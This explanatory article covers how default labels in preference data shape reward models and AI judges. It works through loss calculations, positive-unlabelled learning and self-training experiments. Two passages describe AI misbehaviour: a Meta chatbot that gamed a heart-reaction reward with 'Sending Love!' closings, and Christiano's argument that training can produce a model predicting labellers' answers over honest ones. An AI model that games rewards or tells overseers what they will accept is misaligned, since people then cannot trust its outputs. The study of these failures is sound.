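# Default Labels in Preference Data and What Reward Models and AI Judges Learn from Them

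## What default labels are and where they are used

Developers of language models train some models to tell better answers from worse ones, then use those models to improve the ones that people talk to. They train them on preference data, in which each example has a prompt, two answers, and a label that marks one answer as better. The label is relative, so the better answer may still be wrong. If a person or a program examined the answers before choosing, the label is a verified label, even if the check was inaccurate. A default label comes from a rule that the developer applies to unchecked pairs.

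*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a pair of answers. A user asks for two species of ocean animal. Answer A is "Dolphin and shark." Answer B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." A does what the user asked, while B is longer and names three animals. A language model trained on preference data chose A because the user wanted two species. The same model without that training gave B credit for the fuller list.

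Suppose that nobody has looked at this pair, and the developer knows only that a large model wrote B and a small one wrote A. The developer can fill in a default label, marking B as the winner because the large model wrote it. The developer can instead discard the pair or mark it as a tie. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, gave their annotators both options for clips of video-game play. The developer can also attach a probability, say 80 percent that A is better. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, had a model estimate such probabilities, but they rounded each one to a plain win when it reached 0.8 and left the other pairs out. A label that a model predicts and a developer then trains on is called a pseudo-label.

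### How labels train a reward model

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number, the score. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, describes the usual construction: a language model plus a small extra layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. The Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 formula for ranking things by pairwise comparison, connects scores to labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the two scores, then

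P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing.

Training needs a measure of how badly the scores fit the labels. The standard one is the cross-entropy loss. Write P for the probability above and m for the label, with m = 1 if A won, 0 if B won and 0.5 for a tie:

loss = −[m × log P + (1 − m) × log(1 − P)]

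Training adjusts the model to reduce the average of this loss over all the pairs. Suppose a half-trained reward model gives the dolphin-and-shark answer a score of 1 and the longer list a score of 0. The formula then gives a 0.73 chance that A beats B. The slope of the loss is P − m, which determines how strongly and in which direction training changes the gap between the scores.

| Developer's choice | m | Loss | Push on the gap r(A) − r(B) | Gap at which the loss is lowest |
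|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard the pair | none | none | none | none |
| Mark a tie | 0.5 | 0.81 | 0.23, towards B | 0 |
| Give A 80 percent | 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.07, towards A | 1.39 |
| Default in favour of A | 1 | 0.31 | 0.27, towards A | no limit |
| Default in favour of B | 0 | 1.31 | 0.73, towards B | no limit |

When a pair is labelled as a tie or with a probability, the loss is lowest at a particular gap between the two answers' scores, and training stops widening the gap there. A default label sets no such limit, because the loss keeps falling as the favoured answer's lead grows. Developers limit this in practice, and Lambert reports that they usually pass over the data only once. The training signal is also strongest where the label contradicts the model's current scores, so a wrong default changes the model most on pairs it already had right. Unless the developer adds weights, a label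 from an hour of expert reading counts exactly as much as one from a line of code.

Developers then use the finished reward model to train another model. They may sample several answers and train on the one with the highest score, or use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. Either way, the model being trained learns the score's quirks. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot at Meta trained on a score that predicted heart reactions from users. When the researchers optimised too strongly for that score, the chatbot began closing with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!"

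A judge is any model that picks the better of two answers or decides whether an answer is good. A reward model is one kind of judge, and an ordinary language model prompted to compare two answers is another. Critics, which learn to tell an expert's outputs from those of the model in training, are also judges. Some developers skip the separate judge and use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the answering model itself on the chosen and rejected answers. Mahan and colleagues point out that a reward model and the answering model that is optimal for it are mathematically interchangeable, so the origin of the labels matters just as much in DPO.

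### Four kinds of default

Every default favours one side of a comparison, called the incumbent, over the other, called the challenger. Defaults differ in how the developer picks the incumbent.

One kind of default label fills in the usual outcome, on the assumption that an unchecked case turned out the way most cases do. Han and colleagues labelled every chatbot response without a heart as a negative, although users put hearts on only about 0.1 percent of messages. The default here is an outcome, "no heart", rather than something a person or model wrote.

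Another method has a model solve a problem many times and treats the most common answer as correct. *AIMO-2 Winning Solution* (2025) did this, with up to 32 attempted solutions per problem, for mathematics problems whose source gave no final answer that could be extracted. That answer is the incumbent, and it is also a pseudo-label because it comes from the models' own predictions.

A developer who has demonstrations of a task from a human or an expert can assume that the demonstrator performs better than the model being trained. Ibarz and colleagues first trained a game-playing model to imitate human play. They then paired clips of the model's earliest games with clips of the human play and automatically labeled the human clip as better.

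The last kind ranks answers by source, as in the ocean example. The Allen Institute for AI did this for its open model Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes pairing answers from Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, with worse ones. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports 125,000 such pairs, in which every rejected answer came from a model in the same family about a fiftieth of the size.

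The demonstrator rule is arguably a ranking by source with two entries. It deserves separate treatment because the other source is the model in training, which changes and may surpass the demonstrator while the labels stay the same.

### Why developers use defaults

Human checking is expensive and slow. Lambert estimates that in 2026 one human preference label costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, and that a small contract with a data vendor costs around $500,000. Ibarz and colleagues estimated that an annotator's preferences provide only a few hundred bits of information an hour. Their automatic rule added two labelled pairs for every one they initially requested from the annotator.

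Cost is a weaker reason to use default labels than it used to be, though. By Lambert's figures, a label from a strong language model costs under a cent, so a developer can often afford to have a model read every pair. The total can still be substantial for a large dataset. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) estimate that GPT-4o's ratings cost about $10,000 for Tülu 3, an earlier open training recipe built on 271,000 prompts. They replaced the ratings with a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer, which removed both that cost and the need for a stronger model. They acknowledged that the rule is noisy, since the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer.

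The harder problem is that no check is available for some comparisons. A program can compare a final number with the answer key, or confirm that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g, but it cannot check most open-ended advice this way. Geng and colleagues point to tasks beyond current human expertise, such as a unified theory of physics, for which no annotator could supply a reliable label at any price. Han and colleagues faced a more ordinary case, in which only the user knows whether an answer pleased them and nearly all users leave no reaction.

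### Deference and judgment

A judge shows deference when it picks the incumbent because of its source, even though the content of the answers favours the challenger, and judgment when it picks the better answer regardless of source. Both lead to the same verdict when the incumbent is better, so a high score on those pairs doesn't show whether the judge is deferring. They lead to different verdicts on pairs where a check has found the challenger better.

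Editing a pair can also separate deference from a preference for fuller answers. Suppose a judge prefers the longer list of ocean animals, which came from the large model. Changing only "sharks" to "camels" in that list should make a judge that reads for content switch to the short answer. A judge that still prefers the list is probably responding to a source cue, meaning any visible feature that reveals who produced an answer, such as length, formatting or turns of phrase. Another test is to give the short answer the large model's style without changing its content and see whether the verdict changes. When the incumbent is an outcome with no author, deference means predicting that outcome regardless of what the case contains.

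A judge can defer on difficult physics and judge spelling well, so the useful measure is how often it defers. Relying on the source when the content doesn't settle the question does not count as deference here, because it is a sensible use of the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurs across all cases.

Many default labels are mostly right, which makes it hard to tell whether training on them teaches a model to judge quality or to defer to whichever source the default favours. *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance* (Thakur, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) audited training data for search engines, where developers assume that any passage nobody marked as relevant is irrelevant. In MS MARCO, a widely used collection, up to 56 percent of the training examples contained at least one relevant passage wrongly labelled irrelevant. But each example holds about 25 passages assumed to be irrelevant,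 and the affected examples mostly had only one or two errors, so the large majority of the individual labels were right.

Ranking answers by source did less well in a check described in *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools. The dataset had 12,859 pairs, and its creators had assumed that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 was always better. GPT-4-turbo preferred the other answer in about 2,000 pairs and called about 4,000 a tie. It therefore agreed with the default label in a little over half of all pairs, or roughly 77 percent of those it didn't call a tie. The true share of correct labels may be lower, because language models tend to favour their own answers and GPT-4-turbo is from the same family as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

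What a model learns from preference labels depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Suppose the large model's answer is better in 80 of 100 pairs. Human annotators who err at random on a fifth of all pairs will produce about 80 correct labels. A judge that always picks the better answer will match about 80 of their labels, while a judge that always picks the large model will match only about 68, so training favours picking the better answer. If a default rule instead labels all 100 pairs in favour of the large model, 80 labels are still correct. But the judge that picks the better answer matches 80 labels and the judge that picks the large model matches all 100, so training now favours picking the large model.

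The error rate is the same in both cases, but the default's 20 mistakes all follow one rule, which a model can learn if it can recognise the source. On the default labels, a judge that goes by quality alone cannot get its loss below about 0.50 per pair, while one that goes by source can approach zero. A held-out test with labels from the same default would also rank the source-based judge higher. How much real models rely on the source depends on how easily they can recognise it, how hard quality is to judge from the answers, and how many verified labels the developer mixes in.

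## Filling unchecked cases with the usual outcome

For example, a developer might have 1,000 pairs of answers, each with one answer from an incumbent and one from a challenger. The incumbent's answer is better in 800 of them. The developer can check only 200 pairs, chosen at random, and labels about 160 of these "incumbent wins" and 40 "challenger wins" based on what the checks show. The developer then gives the other 800 pairs the usual outcome, "incumbent wins".

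The incumbent wins 80 percent of the pairs but gets 96 percent of the labels in the finished dataset, 960 to the challenger's 40. The labels are still fairly accurate, since 840 of the 1,000 are right, but all 160 errors are challenger wins labeled as incumbent wins.

### When the judge can see who the incumbent is

Start with a judge that can always tell which answer is the incumbent's. Write p for the true chance that the challenger's answer is better, given everything the judge can read in the pair, and v for the share of pairs the developer checked. A label favours the challenger only if the developer checks the pair and the challenger's answer turns out to be better. Random checking makes these two events independent, so

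P(label = challenger) = v × p

A judge that fits the labels as well as possible learns this product instead of p. With v = 0.2, it gives the challenger a chance of 0.1 when the two answers are evenly matched and 0.2 when the challenger's answer is certainly better. Since 0.2 is the maximum whatever the answers contain, a developer who uses the ordinary cut-off of 0.5 always gets the verdict "incumbent".

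The judge's verdicts are completely deferential, but its learned chances still contain information about quality. Multiplying every chance by 0.2 doesn't change the order of the cases, so the pairs with the highest learned chance of a challenger win are also those with the highest true chance. Dividing the learned chances by v restores the true ones. Lowering the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.1 gives the same verdicts as this correction.

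A developer can use the intact ranking of pairs to find the 50 where the default is most likely wrong. That ranking is less useful in a reward model, which developers use to rank answers rather than pairs. Even when the challenger's answer is certainly better, the learned chance that it wins is only 0.2, which gives the incumbent's answer a 1.39-point lead under the Bradley-Terry formula. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring answer will therefore keep the incumbent's in every pair. Dividing by v corrects the probability for a pair when the developer knows which answer is the incumbent's, but it doesn't correct the score of a single answer, which reinforcement learning uses.

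### When the judge has to guess the source

Preference data usually shows the answers in random order and without names, so a judge has to infer the source from the content. Call the answers A and B. Let q be the chance that A is better and s the chance, judged from the content, that A is the incumbent's. If the developer checks the pair, the label favours A with chance q. If not, it favours A whenever A is the incumbent's. Together:

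P(label = A) = v q + (1 − v) s

When s is 1, B's chance of getting the label is v(1 − q), as in the earlier result. When the answers give no clue to their source, s is 1/2, and the formula exceeds one half exactly when q does, so all the verdicts are correct. The default labels act like coin flips and only lower the judge's confidence. With v = 0.2, the learned chance stays between 0.4 and 0.6, and the gap between the two scores never exceeds 0.41 points.

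Small clues to the source have large effects, though. With v = 0.2 and s = 0.55, the judge picks A unless q, A's chance of being better, is below 0.3. At s = 0.6, the cutoff is 0.1. Once s exceeds 0.625, the judge picks A even if q is zero, because the default alone contributes more than one half. So a judge that is only 63 percent sure who wrote an answer may be unable to reject it. In general, the threshold for s is 1 / (2(1 − v)), which rises quickly as the developer checks more pairs.

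| Share of pairs checked (v) | Value of s above which A wins whatever its quality |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.526 |
| 0.1 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 0.625 |
| 0.4 | 0.833 |
| 0.5 or more | none |

These thresholds hold s fixed while q changes, but the two often move together. The incumbent writes the better answer in 80 percent of pairs, so a good answer is itself a sign that the incumbent wrote it. For a judge that recognises quality perfectly and has no other clue to the source, s is 0.8 when A is better, and the label favours A with chance 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.84. When A is worse, s is 0.2 and the chance is 0.16. This judge picks the better answer every time, and more confidently than it could if s were always 1/2, because the default labels carry information about quality. The damage comes from cues to the source that stay the same when the incumbent's answer is bad, such as a house style or a habitual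 length.

### Learning from positive and unlabelled data

Machine-learning researchers have studied this problem since well before reward models, as positive-unlabelled learning. A positive is a case with the outcome of interest. Some positives are labelled, and the remaining cases, which may be positive or negative, are unlabelled. In the example, the positives are challenger wins. The 40 known wins are labelled, and the other 960 pairs, including the 160 hidden challenger wins, are unlabelled. The developer checked a different 160 of those 960 pairs, but the labels don't record this. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) describes the same loss in medicine, where doctors test both ill and healthy patients but may record only the positive results.

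The rule of dividing by v comes from *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Elkan and Noto, 2008). Elkan and Noto assumed that labelled positives are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive has the same chance of being labelled, whatever its features. They proved that a classifier trained to separate labelled from unlabelled cases then learns the true chance that a case is positive, multiplied by the chance that a positive is labelled. To test this, they drew 500 positive and 1,000 negative points from two overlapping distributions and labelled only 20 percent of the positives. After the correction, the classifier's boundary closely matched that of a classifier trained on all the true labels, wherever both kinds of point were common.

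Elkan and Noto also showed how to split each default label between the two possible outcomes. Suppose each side has an even chance of winning in 100 pairs, and 10 pairs get a challenger label while 90 get an incumbent label. If 40 of those 90 are actually challenger wins, their second method would count each of the 90 as 44 percent a challenger win and 56 percent an incumbent win.

Both methods require v. A developer who logged the checks can look it up, but nobody can work it out from the labels alone. We would expect 40 challenger labels in 1,000 if the developer checked 20 percent of pairs and challengers win 20 percent, if the developer checked every pair and challengers win 4 percent, or if the developer checked 5 percent and challengers win 80 percent. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled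 Data*, point out that estimating the share is impossible without a further assumption.

Elkan and Noto estimated it by averaging the classifier's output over the known positives. In the two-cloud test, 20 labelled points gave an estimate of 0.193, and the true value was 0.2. The method relies on the known positives being unmistakable. du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama (2016), in *Class-prior Estimation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data*, proved that this kind of estimate overstates the share of positives when positives and negatives overlap. Suppose that, judging by content alone, the 40 known challenger wins have an average chance of only 0.6 of being challenger wins. The estimate of v is then 0.12, and the developer concludes that challengers win a third of all pairs when they actually win a fifth.

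### When reviewers check only what looks suspicious

Unless a developer samples pairs at random, people tend to check a pair because something about it caught their eye. Suppose the incumbent's answer has a visible flaw, such as a typo or an abrupt ending, in 200 of the 1,000 pairs. Reviewers still make 200 checks in total, but they check 60 percent of those pairs and 10 percent of the other 800.

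Suppose that in one pair, the incumbent's answer has a typo but is mostly sound, and the challenger has a 0.3 chance of being better. In another pair, the incumbent's answer reads smoothly but probably contains a serious factual mistake, and the challenger has a 0.9 chance of being better.

| | Answer with a typo | Smooth answer, probable mistake |
|---|---|---|
| True chance that the challenger is better | 0.3 | 0.9 |
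| Chance of a check | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Chance the judge learns | 0.18 | 0.09 |
| Learned chance divided by the overall share, 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Learned chance divided by the pair's own chance of a check | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The order of the two cases has reversed because the judge has learned a mixture of which answers are worse and which answers people check. Without a correction, it picks the incumbent in both pairs, which is right for the typo and wrong for the mistake. Dividing by the overall share of pairs checked makes it wrong in both. Dividing by each pair's own chance of being checked would correct the error, if the developer knew those chances. If reviewers never open smooth answers, the judge learns that a challenger never beats one, and division cannot recover the true rate because the learned rate is zero.

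Bekker and Davis call a positive case's chance of being labelled its propensity score. Sometimes an organisation knows these scores, as when a hospital follows a fixed protocol for testing people. When nobody knows them, a case may lack a label because it is unlikely to be positive, or because it would be unlikely to get a label even if it were. To tell these apart, Bekker and Davis assume that the propensity score depends on only a few known features.

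Bekker and colleagues tested that idea on eight datasets, with artificial features that set each positive's chance of a label between 0.2 and 0.8. Learning that chance together with the classifier worked better overall than methods that assumed the same chance for every positive, and better than treating every unlabelled case as negative. However, the researchers gave their method the features that determined the labelling, which a developer would often have to guess.

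The same tests also give reason for caution about simple corrections. Treating unlabelled cases as negative sometimes beat the methods that assumed a constant share. Bekker and colleagues explain that those methods aim for the right total number of positives, so if they choose the wrong cases, they add false positives and still miss the real ones. The typo pair is an example of this error.

Selective checking can still preserve the ranking. The survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* (Bekker and Davis, 2020) shows that cases stay in the same order if the chance of a label rises with the chance that the case is positive. So the ranking would hold if reviewers were more likely to check the pairs where the incumbent's answer is worse. It fails when they choose pairs for some other reason, such as typos.

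Statistical tests can check whether the selection was random. *Verifying the Selected Completely at Random Assumption in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Teisseyre, Furmańczyk and Mielniczuk, 2024) compares the features of the labelled positives with those of the cases most likely to be positive, and treats a large difference as evidence against random selection. The test requires knowing how common positives are, which brings back the earlier problem. A developer with a log of the checks could instead compare checked pairs with unchecked ones.

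Even that comparison can fail to account for why a pair was checked. *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing* (2023) studies patients whose outcomes are known only if a doctor ordered a test. Records omit some of what affects a patient's risk, so tested patients can differ in risk from untested patients with the same recorded features. Similarly, an expert reviewer may open a pair because one claim sounded wrong, for reasons that no recorded feature captures. The verified labels would then be accurate for the pairs that reviewers opened but misleading about the rest. The paper's remedy is to add medical knowledge, for instance that height doesn't affect who gets a cancer test among patients with the same risk. A developer would need similar knowledge about why reviewers open a pair.

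User reactions raise the same difficulty, because users choose when to react. Han and colleagues' chatbot learned to say loving goodbyes, which would fit this pattern if users were more likely to put hearts on warm farewells than on other replies they liked just as much.

### Experiments on missing labels

Relation extraction is the task of listing the facts in a document, such as who produced a song. In DocRED, a widely used dataset for this task, a document mentions nearly 400 pairs of people, places and things on average. Annotators could not check them all, so they reviewed about 28 suggested facts per document, which came from the Wikidata database and from a model. The dataset treats every other pair as "no relation". In *Revisiting DocRED*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2022) had annotators look for the missing facts in 4,053 documents. In the evaluation documents, the count rose from about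 12 facts each to about 35, so the original labels had missed roughly 65 percent of the facts. One article credited a Taylor Swift song to two producers, Max Martin and Shellback, but the dataset listed only Martin.

Tan and colleagues then trained the same model on the old and new labels and tested it on re-annotated documents. Precision is the share of reported facts that were correct, and recall is the share of correct facts that the model reported.

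| Training labels | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.1% | 32.1% |
| Original, with 90% of the "no relation" labels discarded at random | 78.0% | 52.0% |
| Re-annotated | 89.8% | 69.4% |

With the original labels, the model was usually right when it reported a fact, but it missed two thirds of the facts. Discarding most of the defaults recovered about half of the lost recall. The 1,000 comparisons show why this can work. With all the labels, the judge never picks the challenger. If the developer randomly discards 90 percent of the incumbent labels, the judge picks the challenger once the challenger's true chance of winning exceeds 0.45.

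Discarding defaults at random doesn't help with omissions that follow a pattern, because a model can learn a regular omission as easily as it learns a fact. Some omissions in DocRED were regular. For example, annotators might list A as B's sibling but not B as A's. Tan and colleagues used logical rules to add nearly seven facts per evaluation document.

In another experiment, they hid 30 percent of the relations in Re-TACRED, a collection of labelled sentences. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 90.9 to 68.5. When they removed the "no relation" cases, so that the model only had to identify which relation a sentence expressed, the score fell only from 96.8 to 96.5. The model could still distinguish the relations from one another, but it had difficulty choosing between a relation and the default, "no relation".

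The 22-point fall overstates the harm to the model because the researchers also hid relations in the test set. If the hiding was random, the original model's predictions would have scored only about 75 on the damaged test, so roughly 16 of the 22 points could come from the test. The formula also predicts a small effect on the model, because with 70 percent of positives still labelled, the learned chance for a clear positive is 0.7, comfortably above a cut-off of 0.5.

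In *Multi-Label Learning from Single Positive Labels*, Cole, Mac Aodha and colleagues (2021) ran a harsher version with images. They took four collections with complete labels, kept one randomly chosen label per image and treated every other kind of object as absent. Mean average precision fell from 75.8 to 64.1 on COCO, which has 80 kinds of object, and from 89.1 to 85.1 on the smaller VOC12. This measure depends only on how well the model ranks images, so a badly placed cut-off can't explain the drops.

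Under random selection, the ranking should stay the same, at least with unlimited data. Part of the fall in the COCO score came from having fewer positives to learn from. When Cole and colleagues kept one positive per image but supplied all the true negatives, the score was 70.5, so the false negatives account for about 6 of the 12 lost points. The selection also favoured objects in pictures with fewer kinds of object, since a dog alone in a picture always keeps its label, but a dog that is one of five kinds of object keeps it only one time in five. Cole and colleagues also warn that real annotators probably favour familiar or prominent objects, which would bias the labels further.

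The false and missing labels also did more harm when Cole and colleagues trained more of the model. On COCO, these labels lowered performance by 7.7 points when only a final layer was trained on fixed image features, and by 11.7 points when the whole network was trained. Cole and colleagues suggest that training the whole network lets the errors corrupt the features themselves. If the same holds for language, defaults would harm a judge more when a developer trains the entire language model than when they train only the scoring layer.

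In both experiments the default was always the same outcome, "no relation" or "absent", so the model could always identify the outcome favoured by the default. This is similar to a judge comparing responses when the incumbent is identified. Preference pairs with well-hidden sources should be less affected, but neither experiment tests that.

### Predicting the label instead of the truth

In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a general argument about training on labels that are sometimes wrong. He imagines a model that watches video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People write the training answers after seeing what happened. The developer wants the model to work out what will happen and report it, but training could also produce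 a model that works out what will happen and then predicts what the labellers will write.

The two models give the same answers as long as the labellers are right. When someone has deceived the labellers, only the label predictor's answer matches the label, so every uncorrected mistake favours the label predictor. Christiano concludes that if mistakes keep coming and nobody fixes or discards them, training will eventually produce the label predictor, even if it favoured another kind of model at first. He adds that the label predictor may also be simpler, because a model of the world already includes a model of people, while a truthful model needs extra rules for putting the information it holds into words.

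The 1,000 comparisons show how strong this pressure is. Assume the judge can tell both who the incumbent is and which answer is better.

| Judge | Pairs in which it backs the better answer | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the challenger a 4% chance in every pair | 800 | 0.17 |
| Backs the better answer with 84% confidence in every pair | 1,000 | 0.44 |
| Backs the better answer, but with barely over 50% confidence when it is the challenger's | 1,000 | 0.14 |
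| Predicts the label: gives the challenger 20% when its answer is better and 0% otherwise | 800 | 0.10 |

The label predictor has the lowest loss, as Christiano's argument implies. Even a truthful judge that hedges as much as it can without changing its verdicts has a higher loss. But that hedging judge has a lower loss than the one that ignores the answers and always gives the challenger a 4 percent chance. Training on these labels therefore rewards reading the answers, even though the judge that fits them best always picks the incumbent.

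The label predictor's advantage over the hedging judge totals about 56 bits across the 1,000 pairs. Christiano also measures a model's complexity in bits, so a learner that weighs fit against simplicity might still choose the truthful judge if it were more than 56 bits simpler than the label predictor. With a million pairs labelled the same way, the advantage grows to about 56,000 bits, so collecting more data without changing how the developer labels it makes the problem worse.

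The argument requires that the errors be predictable and that the judge can recognise the source. If the errors were random, the judge would still do best by picking the better answer. When s is 1/2, predicting the label and telling the truth lead to the same verdicts.

The example is also easier than the cases that worry Christiano. Its label predictor must identify the better answer in order to predict the checked labels, and a developer who knows v can recover that information by dividing. When a deception has fooled the labellers, nobody knows which labels are wrong or how often, so there is no constant to divide by. If the developer checks nothing, the label predictor only needs to recognise the incumbent and doesn't need to assess quality.

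Christiano's proposed fix includes a second, more reliable labelling process that would supply correct answers in some cases where the ordinary labellers go wrong, so that predicting the ordinary labellers no longer fits the data. He doubted that many details of the proposal would hold up. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, a follow-up developed with Christiano, found many problems with it and ways to patch some of them. The proposal also starts from a set of labels that the developer believes to be correct, and a dataset with 160 hidden challenger wins would not qualify.

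## Using the majority answer as the label

A developer who has verified labels for only a few cases can use self-training to label the rest. The developer trains a model on the verified labels and has it predict labels for the unchecked cases, then adds the most confident predictions to the verified labels and trains again. The new model makes new predictions, and the cycle repeats. The incumbent is whichever label the current model already favours.

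### How self-training helps and how it goes wrong

Suppose a judge gives answer A an 80 percent chance of being better. The push on the gap between the two scores is P − m, the label minus the judge's probability, so a pseudo-label of 0.8 produces no push and the judge learns nothing from the pair. Rounding the label up to a win for A produces a push of 0.2 towards A. This only makes the judge more confident in a choice it had already made, so any real improvement has to show up on other pairs. Training strengthens the features that led to the judge's guess, which can help it choose correctly on similar pairs where it was unsure if the guess was right, but reinforces misleading features if the guess was wrong.

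Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019), in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*, call the harmful case confirmation bias, where a network overfits to its own incorrect pseudo-labels. They studied this on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, using true labels for as few as 500 images. Basic self-training got 52.4 percent of validation images wrong, while a network trained only on the 500 labelled images got about 44 percent of test images wrong, so the pseudo-labels probably did more harm than good. The self-trained network also became more certain of its wrong predictions as training went on.

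Arazo and colleagues made two changes that helped. They included at least 16 images with verified labels in each training batch of 100, where there had been only about one. They also used mixup, which makes the network less confident by training it on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels.

| Validation error on CIFAR-10 | 500 verified labels | 4,000 verified labels |
|---|---|---|
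| Basic self-training | 52.4% | 11.4% |
| At least 16 verified labels per batch | 35.1% | 10.9% |
| Mixup | 32.1% | 7.2% |
| Both | 13.7% | 6.9% |

Mixup is nearly enough on its own with 4,000 labels, but with 500, every batch also needs to include verified labels, because otherwise the pseudo-labels dominate the loss.

### Drift towards the common outcome

Arazo and colleagues studied only balanced classes, whereas incumbents usually win more often than challengers. According to *CReST* (2021), an image classifier trained on skewed classes can produce pseudo-labels that are even more skewed, and training on them makes it worse at the rare classes. *Distribution Aligning Refinery of Pseudo-label for Imbalanced Semi-supervised Learning* (2020) also found pseudo-labels more unbalanced than the true labels. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) found lopsided pseudo-labels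 even when both the labelled and the unlabelled images were balanced, partly because the classifier confused similar classes. It reports that such mistakes almost never correct themselves.

The confidence filter can cause this drift by itself. Suppose the incumbent's answer is better in 800 out of 1,000 pairs. The judge knows which answer is the incumbent's and has a rough estimate of quality that favours the better answer 70 percent of the time. When the judge's quality estimate favours the incumbent, the incumbent's answer has a 90 percent chance of being better. When it favours the challenger, the incumbent's answer still has a 63 percent chance, because it is better in 80 percent of all pairs.

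A developer who keeps only predictions above 80 percent keeps 620 pairs, all labelled as incumbent wins. 560 of those labels are right, so filtering raises accuracy from 80 percent to 90 percent. But the kept pairs contain no challenger wins, and the filter removes the 140 pairs in which the judge's quality assessment correctly favoured the challenger. The judge's probabilities are already perfectly calibrated in this example, so better calibration wouldn't prevent the problem.

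*DeCrisisMB* (2023), a paper on classifying tweets about disasters, also suggests that accurate pseudo-labels are not enough. In its experiment, some classes with few but accurate pseudo-labels had worse results than classes whose pseudo-labels were less accurate but more numerous.

### Self-training on preference pairs

He and colleagues applied the loop to judges of language-model answers. They took about 700,000 preference pairs from eight public datasets, trained a judge based on Llama 3 8B on one sixteenth of them, and hid the labels on the rest. The judge then labelled those pairs, and the researchers kept the labels in which it had at least 80 percent confidence. They ran three rounds and tested each judge on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts with one good and one bad answer each.

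| Judge | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the verified labels only | 68.8% | 52.4% |
| After one round of self-training | 79.0% | 55.3% |
| After two | 82.8% | 62.2% |
| After three | 84.2% | 62.5% |
| Trained on all the true labels | 86.2% | 65.8% |

The Llama judge closed 88 percent of the gap to full labelling, and the smaller Gemma judge, which started with a quarter of the labels, closed 76 percent. The pseudo-labels therefore contained a lot of information about quality. The gains also carried over to DPO training on pairs labelled by Gemma judges. The model scored 2.29 on a chat benchmark when the self-trained judge labelled the pairs, and 1.76 when the judge trained only on verified labels did.

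The average hides one weak category. Longer answers tend to be right in RewardBench's easy chat category, and simpler ones in its hard chat category. Gemma's accuracy on hard chat fell from 50 percent to 36 percent, which is worse than chance. Almost all of the drop came from the first round of training on true labels, and a judge trained on all the true labels did no better, so the pseudo-labels merely preserved an existing bias. PairRM, a small ready-made judge that He and colleagues self-trained without verified labels, gives clearer evidence of harm. Its accuracy rose from 40 to 89 percent on safety but fell from 53 to 43 percent on hard chat. Self-training may have strengthened a bias towards longer answers, which would explain the fall, but nobody tested this by editing the answers.

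### Taking a vote

A label from a single answer depends partly on chance, since language models usually sample their words at random. Taking the majority of many answers removes much of that chance. This corrects occasional mistakes, but it makes a wrong label more likely when the model usually gives the same wrong answer. If a model has a 30 percent chance of error on each independent attempt, and all the wrong answers agree, the majority of 15 attempts is wrong only 5 percent of the time. If the chance of error is 60 percent, the majority is wrong 79 percent of the time.

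In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) used majority votes to train judges that mark each step of a mathematical solution as correct or incorrect. They had a model check each solution 16 times, took the majority verdict on each step, and trained a judge on one of the written checks that matched those verdicts. The judges were tested on ProcessBench, where they must find the first wrong step in a solution or confirm that there is none.

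A judge trained on majority verdicts scored 67.5 on this test, compared with 63.9 for a judge trained on single checks and 66.4 for a judge trained on checks from a model that could see the correct final answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that seeing the answer biased that model's checks. It accepted flawed steps in solutions that reached the right answer and rejected sound steps in solutions that didn't. The researchers also marked 788 steps by hand without seeing the labels. Their marks matched the majority verdicts on 89 percent of steps and the single checks on 76 percent.

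These votes are pseudo-labels, but the model read every step before voting, and no author or outcome was favored by default. They show that a model can learn judgment from majority labels when the individual votes depend on the content.

### Majority votes as rewards

A developer can also skip the judge and use the vote to train the answering model. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *TTRL*, using reinforcement learning on test questions whose answers they withheld. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program extracts the final answers and finds the most common one. Each of the 32 solutions kept for training earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the most common answer and 0 otherwise. After each update the model votes again, so the labels change along with the model.

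On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, the average accuracy of single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 46.7 to 83.4 percent. On AIME 2024, a much harder set of 30 problems, it rose from 12.9 to 40.2 percent. The method didn't help on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, where the same model's accuracy fell from 29.1 to 27.7 percent.

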